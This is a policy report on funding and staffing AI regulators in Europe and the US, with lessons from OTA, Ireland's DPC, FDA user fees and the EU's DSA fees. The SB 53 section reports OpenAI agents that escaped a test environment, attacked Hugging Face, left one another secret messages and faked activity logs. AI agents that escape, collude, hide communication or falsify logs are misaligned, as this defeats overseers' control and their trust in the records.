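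A well-funded regulator would also take clear cases first, because a win shows other companies how the law applies to them, so choosing easy cases is weak evidence that a regulator is short of money. Stronger evidence would be a regulator that knew of serious problems but repeatedly left the difficult ones alone, but few regulators publish a list of the cases they decided not to open. The Clearview case counts against the simplest version of the theory, since the ICO pursued the case after losing the first round.

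### Do existing regulators know their sectors better?

*Position zur nationalen Durchfuehrung der KI Verordnung* (2026), from the German association BVDW, makes two arguments for giving AI work to existing regulators: they understand the industries concerned, and using them avoids building a second bureaucracy.

Finance is the best example of existing regulators' sector knowledge. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out that banks have used machine learning for decades and that their supervisors have long tested these models. In evidence to the Bundestag, Kilian (2026) noted that Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, already checks AI components in the models banks use to estimate credit risk. BaFin would have to adapt those checks to the AI Act but wouldn't need to invent them. A new AI agency would take years to learn as much about banking,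 and banks would have to answer to two supervisors about the same model.

A regulator's knowledge of its sector is less useful if it has never examined software. Novelli and colleagues thought that Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a broad regulator, might lack AI expertise, and that state data protection authorities understood privacy but might miss AI's other effects. They also warned that existing agencies could quarrel over their mandates or focus too narrowly on their own sectors.

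Giving AI duties to existing regulators can also create duplication. BVDW itself warned in its 2025 paper that building AI skills at several authorities in parallel would take considerable resources and could create the duplicate structures that everyone wanted to avoid. If each of Ireland's 15 bodies hired two AI specialists, the country would need 30. A shared team of ten might do the same work if most of the bodies had only occasional AI cases, though it would have to turn some away when several arrived at once.

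Novelli and colleagues therefore prefer a third design for national authorities, in which a centre of AI experts sits inside an existing regulator and works with people who know the sector. Germany has adopted something close to this by giving the Bundesnetzagentur a co-ordination and competence centre, and Ireland's AI Office is meant to play a similar role. In its comments on the German draft, the state of Hessen found it understandable to involve existing authorities instead of building a separate structure, but expected the federal system to make this difficult in practice. Germany's states will supervise AI used by their own public bodies, so a company that sells the same software to all 16 states could face 16 different interpretations of the rules.

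Giving AI duties to existing regulators settles who should do the work and may reduce how many people it takes, but it doesn't fund them. BaFin's examiners may be the best people in Germany to inspect a credit model, but unless BaFin hires more of them, working on the AI Act will leave them less time for banks' other risks. BaFin is better placed than most regulators to hire because the companies it supervises fund it.

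Relying on existing regulators can also leave gaps between their powers. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Ofcom concluded that it could investigate X but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover every kind of chatbot. The ICO could investigate both X and Grok's developer, xAI, because data protection law applies to almost any company that handles personal data. But it could examine only how they had used people's data, a narrower question than whether the chatbot was safe.

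## Can American states and cities enforce their own AI laws?

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so American states and cities have written their own, while some politicians in Washington have tried to override them. Like European governments, they mostly gave the work to existing agencies. New York City's consumer protection department enforces a law on hiring software, and California's disaster agency receives reports about dangerous AI models. From January 2027, New York State's financial regulator will supervise the companies that build those models. New York City's hiring law has been in force longest, and state auditors have measured how well the city enforces it.

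### What New York City asks of employers

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses methods such as machine learning or statistics to help employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, employers using such software have had to pay for an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the software, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

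In a Local Law 144 audit, the auditor calculates what share of each sex, race and ethnic group the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one, as AI Audits USA explains. If a tool selects 50% of white men, the highest share, and 30% of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.6. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can post a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants might use the figure against the employer in a discrimination claim.

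The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Penalties start at $500 and rise to $1,500, and each day of use can count as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe about $44,000.

Applicants can complain through 311, the city's general helpline, whose operators are supposed to pass complaints to DCWP. But applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to call.

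### What the auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

The auditors also made test calls to 311. DCI Consulting reports that operators mishandled most of them and that the city's instructions for filing complaints were unclear. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of these complaint-handling problems and partly because DCWP's own reviews were inaccurate (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)).

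The comparison is much better evidence about DCWP than about employers' compliance, because the auditors and DCWP examined the same 32 companies and the auditors found far more potential violations. The 17 instances the auditors found don't show that half of the companies broke the law, since they were only potential violations and one company could account for several of them. The findings on 32 companies also reveal little about the city's other employers.

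More money would not necessarily have closed that gap. DCWP's reviewers had already spent time on these companies and missed the problems, so they may have needed training or a better checklist more than extra colleagues. Telling 311 operators where to send complaints also costs little.

It would be harder to catch employers that hide their use of AI. According to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, DCWP had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose AI use or post an audit. An employer may have posted no audit because it uses no such tool, because its lawyers decided the law doesn't cover its tool, or because it is ignoring the law. To find out which, the city would have to question employers or get customer lists from the companies that sell the software.

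Researchers at Cornell University had earlier found that few employers disclosed anything under the law, and that there was no mechanism for checking what employers did disclose (PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*).

DCWP promised to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations. The New York City Council has since passed another law on the subject, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders research into how automated tools affect employees. The research could reveal harms that the annual bias audits don't measure, but it won't identify employers that never commissioned an audit.

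### What California asks of AI developers

California's SB 53 applies to companies that develop frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Mission Local reports that SB 1047 would have required leading developers to hire outside auditors every year and keep a way to shut their models down. A draft of SB 53 also included annual outside audits, starting in 2030, but the final law requires neither the audits nor a way to shut models down.

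The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Since January 2026 they have had to:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish transparency reports about their models;
- report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat;
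- send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O’Melveny.

The internal-use summaries could be the most valuable of these, because they cover models that the public has never seen and that the EU's AI Office may have no right to examine. But Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* quotes the law as requiring a summary every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The duty also covers only assessments that the developer has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring companies to report their risk assessments, without setting a minimum standard for them, gives companies a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones.

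### The first serious incident

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Arnold and Llerena explain how that could happen. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this last requirement would be the hardest to satisfy. They also noted that the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

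Better evidence of deception appeared after Snow testified. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found where the messages were posted, and 700 joined the attack. Lawyers could still argue about catastrophic risk, but the case for a report was stronger than it had looked on 10 August. Under the law, a company has no duty to tell the state about the most important facts until it has established them.

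A report might have added little anyway, because OpenAI's public account had probably already covered most of what the statute requires. According to CounselStack's copy of the statute, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

Wiener says SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He wrote both bills and was running for Congress when he said so, but an annual audit could plausibly have examined OpenAI's test environment before the agents escaped from it. An auditor might still have missed the flaw they exploited, since nobody had known about it.

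California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). This was the state's most forceful response, and it didn't depend on OpenAI having filed a report. A subpoena can demand internal records that no incident report would contain.

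### Who reads the reports?

Cal OES, whose cybersecurity centre runs the portal for SB 53 reports, normally deals with wildfires, earthquakes and emergency calls. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) shows that the governor proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the office in 2026–27, but $2.4 billion of that was for grants and disaster funding. The attorney general's Department of Justice was due to get $1.3 billion and 6,093 positions for all its work, from gun records to antitrust cases.

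These totals don't show how much money or how many posts came with SB 53. The EU AI Office's total headcount is misleading in the same way, though less so, because it includes staff outside the safety unit. A large budget also doesn't guarantee technical skill. Cal OES expected to finish a new digital system for emergency calls by 2022. It has spent $456.6 million on the system since 2019 and now expects to finish in 2030.

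Cal OES has hired at least one person who knows the subject well, Michael Chen. While at the University of Oxford, he worked on *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53 published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Competition for such people is strong, and one other contributor to the guide has since joined Anthropic and another has joined OpenAI.

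SB 53 also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. The consortium's job is only to develop a framework for creating the cluster, ideally at the University of California. It is unclear whether the state has since paid for the planning, let alone the computers. Without those computers, state officials or university researchers who wanted to check a developer's results on a large scale would have to find computing elsewhere.

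*Trust but Verify* is broadly favourable to SB 53. Singer and colleagues write that regulating early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims. This approach is called "trust but verify", a name that comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

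California has so far done better at the first half than the second. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to test companies' claims, and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They regard SB 53 as a critical first step and expect it to inform later policy. That is a fair defence of a law in its first year, provided the law produces the evidence. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

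Cal OES must send lawmakers its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. If companies have reported no incidents that meet the threshold, the report could be almost empty, even though AI agents attacked several outside organisations during the year.

### An office that can charge the companies

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the day California's report is due. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and approved amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53. The two laws share the published frameworks and the definition of a critical safety incident, so New York has the same difficulty over Hugging Face. Illinois has also adopted that definition.

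New York has done more than California to provide for enforcement. The Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office will receive incident reports from developers and the public, and must publish an annual report on AI safety. It also has rulemaking and enforcement authority that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls "broad". Its power to write rules may be the most useful, because if a type of report has too little detail, the office may be able to ask for more without a new law.

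The office will also have income from large developers, which must pay a share of its administrative costs. These developers must file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. PolicyRisk says that from 1 January 2027 they can't develop, deploy or run a frontier model in New York unless they have filed the statement and paid their share. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50.

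If the office employed 20 specialists at the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 per post, and ten developers split the $7 million bill equally, each would pay $700,000, or 0.14% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. Even an office several times larger would be cheap for these companies. The arrangement resembles the fees that fund Ofcom and BaFin, and it protects the office from some of the annual budget fights that CAISI faces. Companies can't withhold the money to punish their regulator for an awkward finding, even though they fund it.

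The weak point is that the fees and the duties begin on the same day, so the department has to hire the first staff with money from elsewhere or open the office without staff. The office didn't yet have a name when the law firm Davis Polk summarised the final Act. It is unclear how many people it will have in January and whether any of them can evaluate a model.

### Telling whether a disclosure is true

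Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will monitor every dangerous cyber test live and stop the test within ten minutes if an agent reaches the internet. A lawyer at Cal OES or the New York office can confirm in an afternoon that the company published the promise. Checking whether the company kept it requires the test logs and enough experience to notice what is missing from them. Judging whether ten minutes is fast enough is harder still, because that depends on what the model could do in that time. An office needs the same skills to run its own evaluations, and neither state has yet shown that it has a team with them.

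Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) likewise criticizes the law for requiring companies to keep their own commitments without including a systematic way to verify that they do. Enforcement therefore depends on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants stronger federal rules, so it has reason to stress the law's faults, but Bauer-Kahan's uncertainty seven months after the law took effect supports its point.

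Holding companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to make vague ones. A developer that commits to a ten-minute shutdown can be fined for taking twenty, while it is much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate monitoring". The state could counter this by setting minimum standards for the frameworks, but SB 53 lets companies choose their own standards.

More money alone won't equip states to deal with national security. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the expertise and political legitimacy as well as the resources, so the federal government would take the lead in the most serious cases. But some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal models. A summary that worries an official in Illinois may therefore never reach the engineers at CAISI, who could make more sense of it.

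### What outsiders can check

Defenders of disclosure laws reply that the state doesn't have to do all the checking. Once a company publishes its safety promises, journalists, academics, rival companies and its own employees can compare them with what it does. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

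Events in the summer of 2026 support this argument. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website, and independent researchers uncovered the RubyGems case. Arnold and Llerena call outside experts "invaluable" in analysing the Hugging Face attack, and most of those experts worked outside government.

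All three incidents, however, left traces on somebody else's computers. A model that deceived its developer without leaving the company's network would give outsiders nothing to find. The documents most likely to reveal such a case are confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law (California Legislature). Companies can also remove sensitive details from what they publish. California and New York require them to explain what they removed and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could read it later.

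Companies usually set the terms when outside experts investigate them. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident. They could explain in detail what the agents did, but not whether managers had ignored warnings. A regulator would need the missing information to decide whether OpenAI had followed its own framework.

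That leaves employees, who may know about a problem long before anybody else. An earlier version of SB 53 protected employees and contractors who reported risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group. Those left out may include some of the people who see the most, since developers often use contractors to test their models. Whistleblowers also need somebody competent to receive their evidence. An engineer might risk their career to send Cal OES falsified test results, and the office might have nobody who can recognise the falsification.

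### Paying private verifiers

California is now trying to fill the gap with private organisations. Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent groups that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors and rules on their independence. On 18 November 2026, his administration recommended going much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and release their models. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

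These proposals would restore much of what Newsom vetoed in 2024. They are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to act on them.

A legal duty to admit private verifiers would stop companies from setting the kind of limits OpenAI imposed on METR and Redwood. But the state, like CAISI under the Great American AI Act, would still need its own experts to check the verifiers' work, and someone to notice when a company hadn't hired a verifier. New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent audits since 2023, and the city's own inspectors looked at 32 companies and found one problem.

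## What happened to older watchdogs when their money was cut or secured?

The AI offices in Washington, London and Brussels are only about three years old, too young to show whether a weak office usually recovers, so the evidence here comes from older bodies. The US Congress closed its own technology advisory office in 1995. Ireland slowly built up a privacy regulator that began far too small for its job. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Commission charge companies for the cost of supervising them.

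### An office that Congress closed but never abolished

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts. The office gave committees early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications in just over two decades.

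The Office of Technology Assessment's annual budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995 ($33.4 million in 2019 prices). Counts of its staff vary. The law capped its employees at 143, but budget documents reported 210 staff in 1993, probably because they had started to include contractors. Shortly before the office closed, AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) put the figure at 190.

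Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995, having promised to shrink the government. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) points out that OTA cost less than 1% of Congress's budget, but it was an easy target. Its reports often took 18 months or more, so some arrived after the votes they were meant to inform. Critics said that it duplicated other agencies' work, and some Republicans had thought it biased ever since it cast doubt on President Reagan's missile defence plan. Congress rejected a proposal to keep a smaller version inside the Congressional Research Service for $15 million a year. It gave OTA $3.6 million to close down, and the money ran out in February 1996.

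Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA. The office still has statutory duties and powers, and congressional leaders could appoint its board at any time, but it has had no staff for 30 years.

The House committee that cut the funding expected other bodies to take over any essential work. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had warned that the most obvious candidate, Congress's audit agency, wasn't equipped for it. Only 4% of its staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering, while 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates in those fields. Congress used the National Academies, which advise the government on science, more at first, but soon returned to about the previous level. On AI, lobbyists, companies and outside groups now fill the gap, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

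Attempts to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) have failed repeatedly. House members proposed $2.5 million to restart it in 2011, 2014, 2016, 2017 and 2018, and lost each time. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final law left the money out. A separate bill to modernise OTA had 51 co-sponsors in the House that year, 31 in the next Congress and 11 in the one after. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million.

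### Did the auditors fill the gap?

Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), began assessing technologies in 2002 with a pilot project that cost up to $500,000. It had published only 16 assessments by April 2020. In 2019, with Congress's encouragement, it set up a dedicated science and technology team of 49 people. The team had more than 100 people by April 2021, according to *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO’s Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program* (Graves and Lips, 2021).

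Its output has grown as well. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Williams Brown, 2026) lists 44 assessments completed or under way since 2019. Eight have AI in the title, on subjects such as medical diagnosis, drug development and the environmental effects of generative AI. Congress therefore regained much of what it had lost, but only after about 24 years. The new team also does other work, including audits of federal science programmes, and it belongs to an agency of more than 3,000 people with an auditing culture. Graves and Lips thought the team's biggest difficulty would be getting its work through GAO's clearance process. They urged Congress to give the team more independence and its own budget line.

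Duffany reports that opponents of bringing OTA back still cite GAO's work as a sufficient alternative. In 2018 Congress commissioned a study from the National Academy of Public Administration to assess whether Congress needed a separate body for science advice. But the academy's panel didn't evaluate reviving OTA, because it believed that Congress had already chosen GAO for the job.

GAO's team can't fully explain why OTA hasn't been revived, since attempts to revive it were already failing when GAO did very little technology assessment. Michael McCord, a member of the academy's panel, doubted that a revived office would keep its support when Congress had declined to fund one for 25 years. Congress could also have both bodies. In *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, Zach Graves and Daniel Schuman favour reviving OTA and strengthening GAO's team, with each specialising in different work.

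Relying on GAO for technology advice also exposes that advice to political fights over GAO's budget. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting the budget by 49%. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned that he would have to stop all technical assistance and reduce investment in science and technology. Congress kept the budget flat instead. The House committee proposed another cut, of 25%, in May 2026, while a Senate draft in November offered a rise of nearly 6% (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). Even with that rise, GAO expects to have 10% fewer staff in 2027 than in late 2024, because its costs have grown while its budget hasn't.

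The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill that still needed sponsors in July, would write the team into law and give it $13.4 million a year for ten years. GAO's personnel budget is about $221,000 per employee, so that sum would pay for roughly 61 people. The team had more people than that in 2021 and would still need money from GAO's general budget. Being written into law would make the team harder to abolish, but it did not stop OTA, which has been in statute since 1972, from losing its funding.

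### Ireland's small regulator for big companies

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. Meta, Google, LinkedIn and many other American companies had chosen Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) became their lead regulator for the whole EU. The DPC's budget rose from €1.9 million in 2014 to €11.7 million in 2018, and it had about 110 staff at the end of 2018.

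The DPC was slow to produce decisions, though it and its critics disagreed about how slow. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, said that 98% of the 164 major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The DPC replied with a different measure, saying that by the end of 2021 it had concluded 65% of the cross-border complaints it had handled as lead regulator since 2018.

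Both figures could be right, because a regulator can settle hundreds of small complaints in a year while its most important investigations stay open. The campaigners counted how many big cases had reached a draft decision that other countries' regulators could examine, which is the better guide to whether the DPC could handle the largest companies. The DPC counted complaints from individuals, many of which it could close without a formal ruling, and its figure is more useful for judging what happened to those people.

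The DPC then issued large fines, including €225 million against WhatsApp in 2021 and €1.2 billion against its parent company, Meta, in 2023. Its fines since May 2018 had reached €4.04 billion by the end of 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). The 2024 total of €652 million included €310 million from LinkedIn and €251 million from Meta (Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024*).

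| Year | New cases | Cases concluded | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11,091 | 10,510 | €652m |
| 2025 | 16,160 | 11,734 | €531m |

The fines make the DPC look stronger than it had become. Other European regulators can object to its draft decisions, and a board of all the regulators can overrule it. The DPC had proposed fining WhatsApp no more than €50 million, and in the €1.2 billion case it had proposed no fine. A few cases also make up most of the totals, and one decision against TikTok accounts for nearly all of the 2025 figure. Companies have appealed against the largest fines, so the state has collected far less than the DPC has imposed.

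The growth in staff is stronger evidence. Euronews reported that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) grew from 213 staff in early 2024 to 251, and the *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the number at 295 at the end of 2025, more than double the figure seven years earlier. By then the DPC had three commissioners instead of one and was also supervising how companies train AI. In 2024 it made Meta halt an AI tool in Europe because of concerns about the use of people's data.

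The DPC still thinks it is too small. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) reports that the DPC compared its 280 people and €29.4 million for all its work with the 270 people and €55 million the European Commission had for the Digital Services Act alone. The DPC also reminded the government that EU countries and members of the European Parliament were watching how it handled big technology companies.

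The DPC's caseload supports its request. In 2025 the DPC concluded 12% more cases than in 2024 but received 45% more. New cases exceeded concluded ones by 4,426, up from 581 the year before. If that continues, the DPC will have a new backlog despite having its largest staff ever.

Ireland's experience is good evidence that a weak office can grow. But its DPC started with legal powers that CAISI and AISI lack, and foreign regulators corrected some of its most lenient decisions while it was growing. The EU's AI Office has comparable legal powers, but no peer regulators can overrule it.

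### Drug makers pay for faster reviews

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. By the early 1990s it had too few reviewers, and patients and drug makers complained about delays. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviews and spend the money on hiring. In return, the FDA agreed to act on 90% of applications within 12 months. Congress shortened the deadline to 10 months in 1997, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008). Priority drugs had a six-month target.

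The fees sped up drug reviews, as the companies wanted. They allowed the FDA to roughly double its drug-review staff in little more than a decade. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Fees now pay for around two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

Critics worried from the start that the FDA would depend too heavily on drug makers for its income (*Prescription for Error?*, Harvard Magazine, 2008). A single company can't punish the FDA by withholding a fee, because the company needs approval to sell its drug. The industry has more influence as a group, because the fees lapse unless Congress renews them every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the companies before each renewal. Missing a target isn't illegal, but a poor record could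 endanger the fees that pay many of the agency's reviewers.

Fees can also unbalance an agency. For the first ten years, the FDA couldn't spend its fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale, so that work had to rely on ordinary appropriations. To keep collecting fees, the agency also had to maintain its own spending on reviews, which left other work, such as inspections, more exposed to cuts. As a result, product approval was the best-funded part of the agency.

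### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two Harvard medical researchers published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about the deadlines. They collected approval times for every new type of drug the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After 1992, approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline, which they hadn't done in earlier decades. The researchers then compared what happened to the drugs after they went on sale.

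Drugs that the FDA approved in those two months had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company would later withdraw the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and the odds that it would later carry the FDA's most serious warning were 4.4 times as high. These estimates are imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and the range for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8 times.

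The FDA disputed the study and was already preparing its reply when Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* covered the findings. Its staff argued that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that correcting the data weakened the link. Carpenter and colleagues checked their analysis and stood by the conclusion.

The difficulty of some cases may also explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. A drug with worrying trial results would use up most of the time available and might also be more likely to cause harm later. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, which should have been among the most difficult.

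The fees may have done more good than any harm the deadlines caused. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2005 that quicker access to drugs under the Act had saved at least 140,000 years of patients' lives, and that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

Carpenter and colleagues recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", according to Psychiatric Times, and believed this would keep reviews just as quick without the extra risk. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, went further and wanted Congress to repeal the 1992 fee law. He told HealthDay's *Drugs Approved Under Deadline More Likely to Run Into Trouble Later* that the FDA needed more resources without having to decide too quickly. An agency can be given money without deadlines, even though the 1992 law joined the two.

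### Europe's fee on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission supervises these companies and charges them for the cost. These fees are reserved for supervision (European Commission, 2023), so the supervision team doesn't have to compete with farm subsidies or research grants for the money.

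The Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them by the number of services it supervises, allowing for any that joined partway through the year. It then adjusts each service's share for its number of users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year.

Suppose that supervision costs €50 million and covers 25 services. The basic amount would be €2 million per service, and a service with twice the average number of users would owe about €4 million. If its owner had made a profit of €4 billion, the cap would reduce the bill to €2 million. If the owner had made a loss, the service would owe nothing, however many users it had. Meta complained in 2024 that this method left profitable companies paying a disproportionate share.

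The total, which covers staff, administration and enforcement, rose from €45 million for 2024 to €58.2 million for 2025, according to PYMNTS's *A Drop in the Bucket* (2025). If the DPC's figures are right, the Commission has built a team of 270 in a few years, nearly four times as many people as the AI Office's two main enforcement units had in August 2026. Even so, the Commission did not issue its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, until December 2025, more than two years after the largest platforms' duties began.

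Companies can challenge the fee in court as well as the fines. Meta and TikTok sued over their 2023 bills, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled, on procedural grounds, the decisions that set them. The Commission had estimated each platform's users with data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and had attached its method to each bill (General Court of the European Union's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025)). The court held that the method was an essential part of the calculation and so belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and national governments can block.

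The companies still had to pay. The court found no error in the obligation to pay and kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly (the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025)). It didn't decide whether the outside data were accurate enough (Tar and Newman's *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (2025)). By March 2026 Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon and Stripchat had filed new cases over the fees (MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026)). The fee has given the Commission a steady income, but its lawyers have to keep defending it in court.

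The AI Act has no equivalent annual fee for developers of general-purpose models, so the AI Office depends on the EU's budget. The Commission also had no plans to charge a fee under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

As in New York, a fee for AI supervision would cost each developer little. The Digital Services Act team costs about €204,000 per person, including non-salary spending. At that rate, the 111 people the AI Office hopes to have in its two main units by the end of 2027 would cost €22.6 million a year. If ten developers split that equally, each would pay about €2.3 million a year.

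### Would the same arrangements work for AI testing?

Europe's formula would suit AI developers poorly. It charges by number of users, but an unreleased model has none, even though it may be the company's most dangerous. Its cap depends on profit, and an AI company can lose billions of dollars a year while it builds its most powerful systems. The equal split above avoids both problems but would burden small developers. A charge for each model tested would follow the office's costs more closely, but it would give companies a reason to argue that a new version isn't a new model.

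An AI office could easily bill ten companies, but relying on so few for its income would be risky. The FDA receives applications from many drug makers, so its income barely changes if one stops developing drugs. If an AI office charged companies by size, one or two might provide half its budget. If one of those merged, went bankrupt or left the market, the office would have to cut staff unless the law let it raise the other companies' fees or draw on public money.

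Drug makers accepted fees because they couldn't sell a new drug until the FDA had finished reviewing it. An AI developer in the United States or Britain can release a model without government approval, so it gains much less from a faster test. Lawmakers would probably have to impose a fee without the industry's support.

If a government required approval before release, it would face the FDA's problem with deadlines almost immediately. Some testers already get only days with a new model. A legal deadline of, say, three weeks would help companies plan, but it could also push an office to approve a model before its tests were complete. Carpenter and colleagues' advice would apply here too, and the office should spend the fees on more evaluators and be allowed to extend a review when a result is unclear.

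Mistakes would also be harder to correct. A company can withdraw a harmful drug and doctors can stop prescribing it, but nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them.

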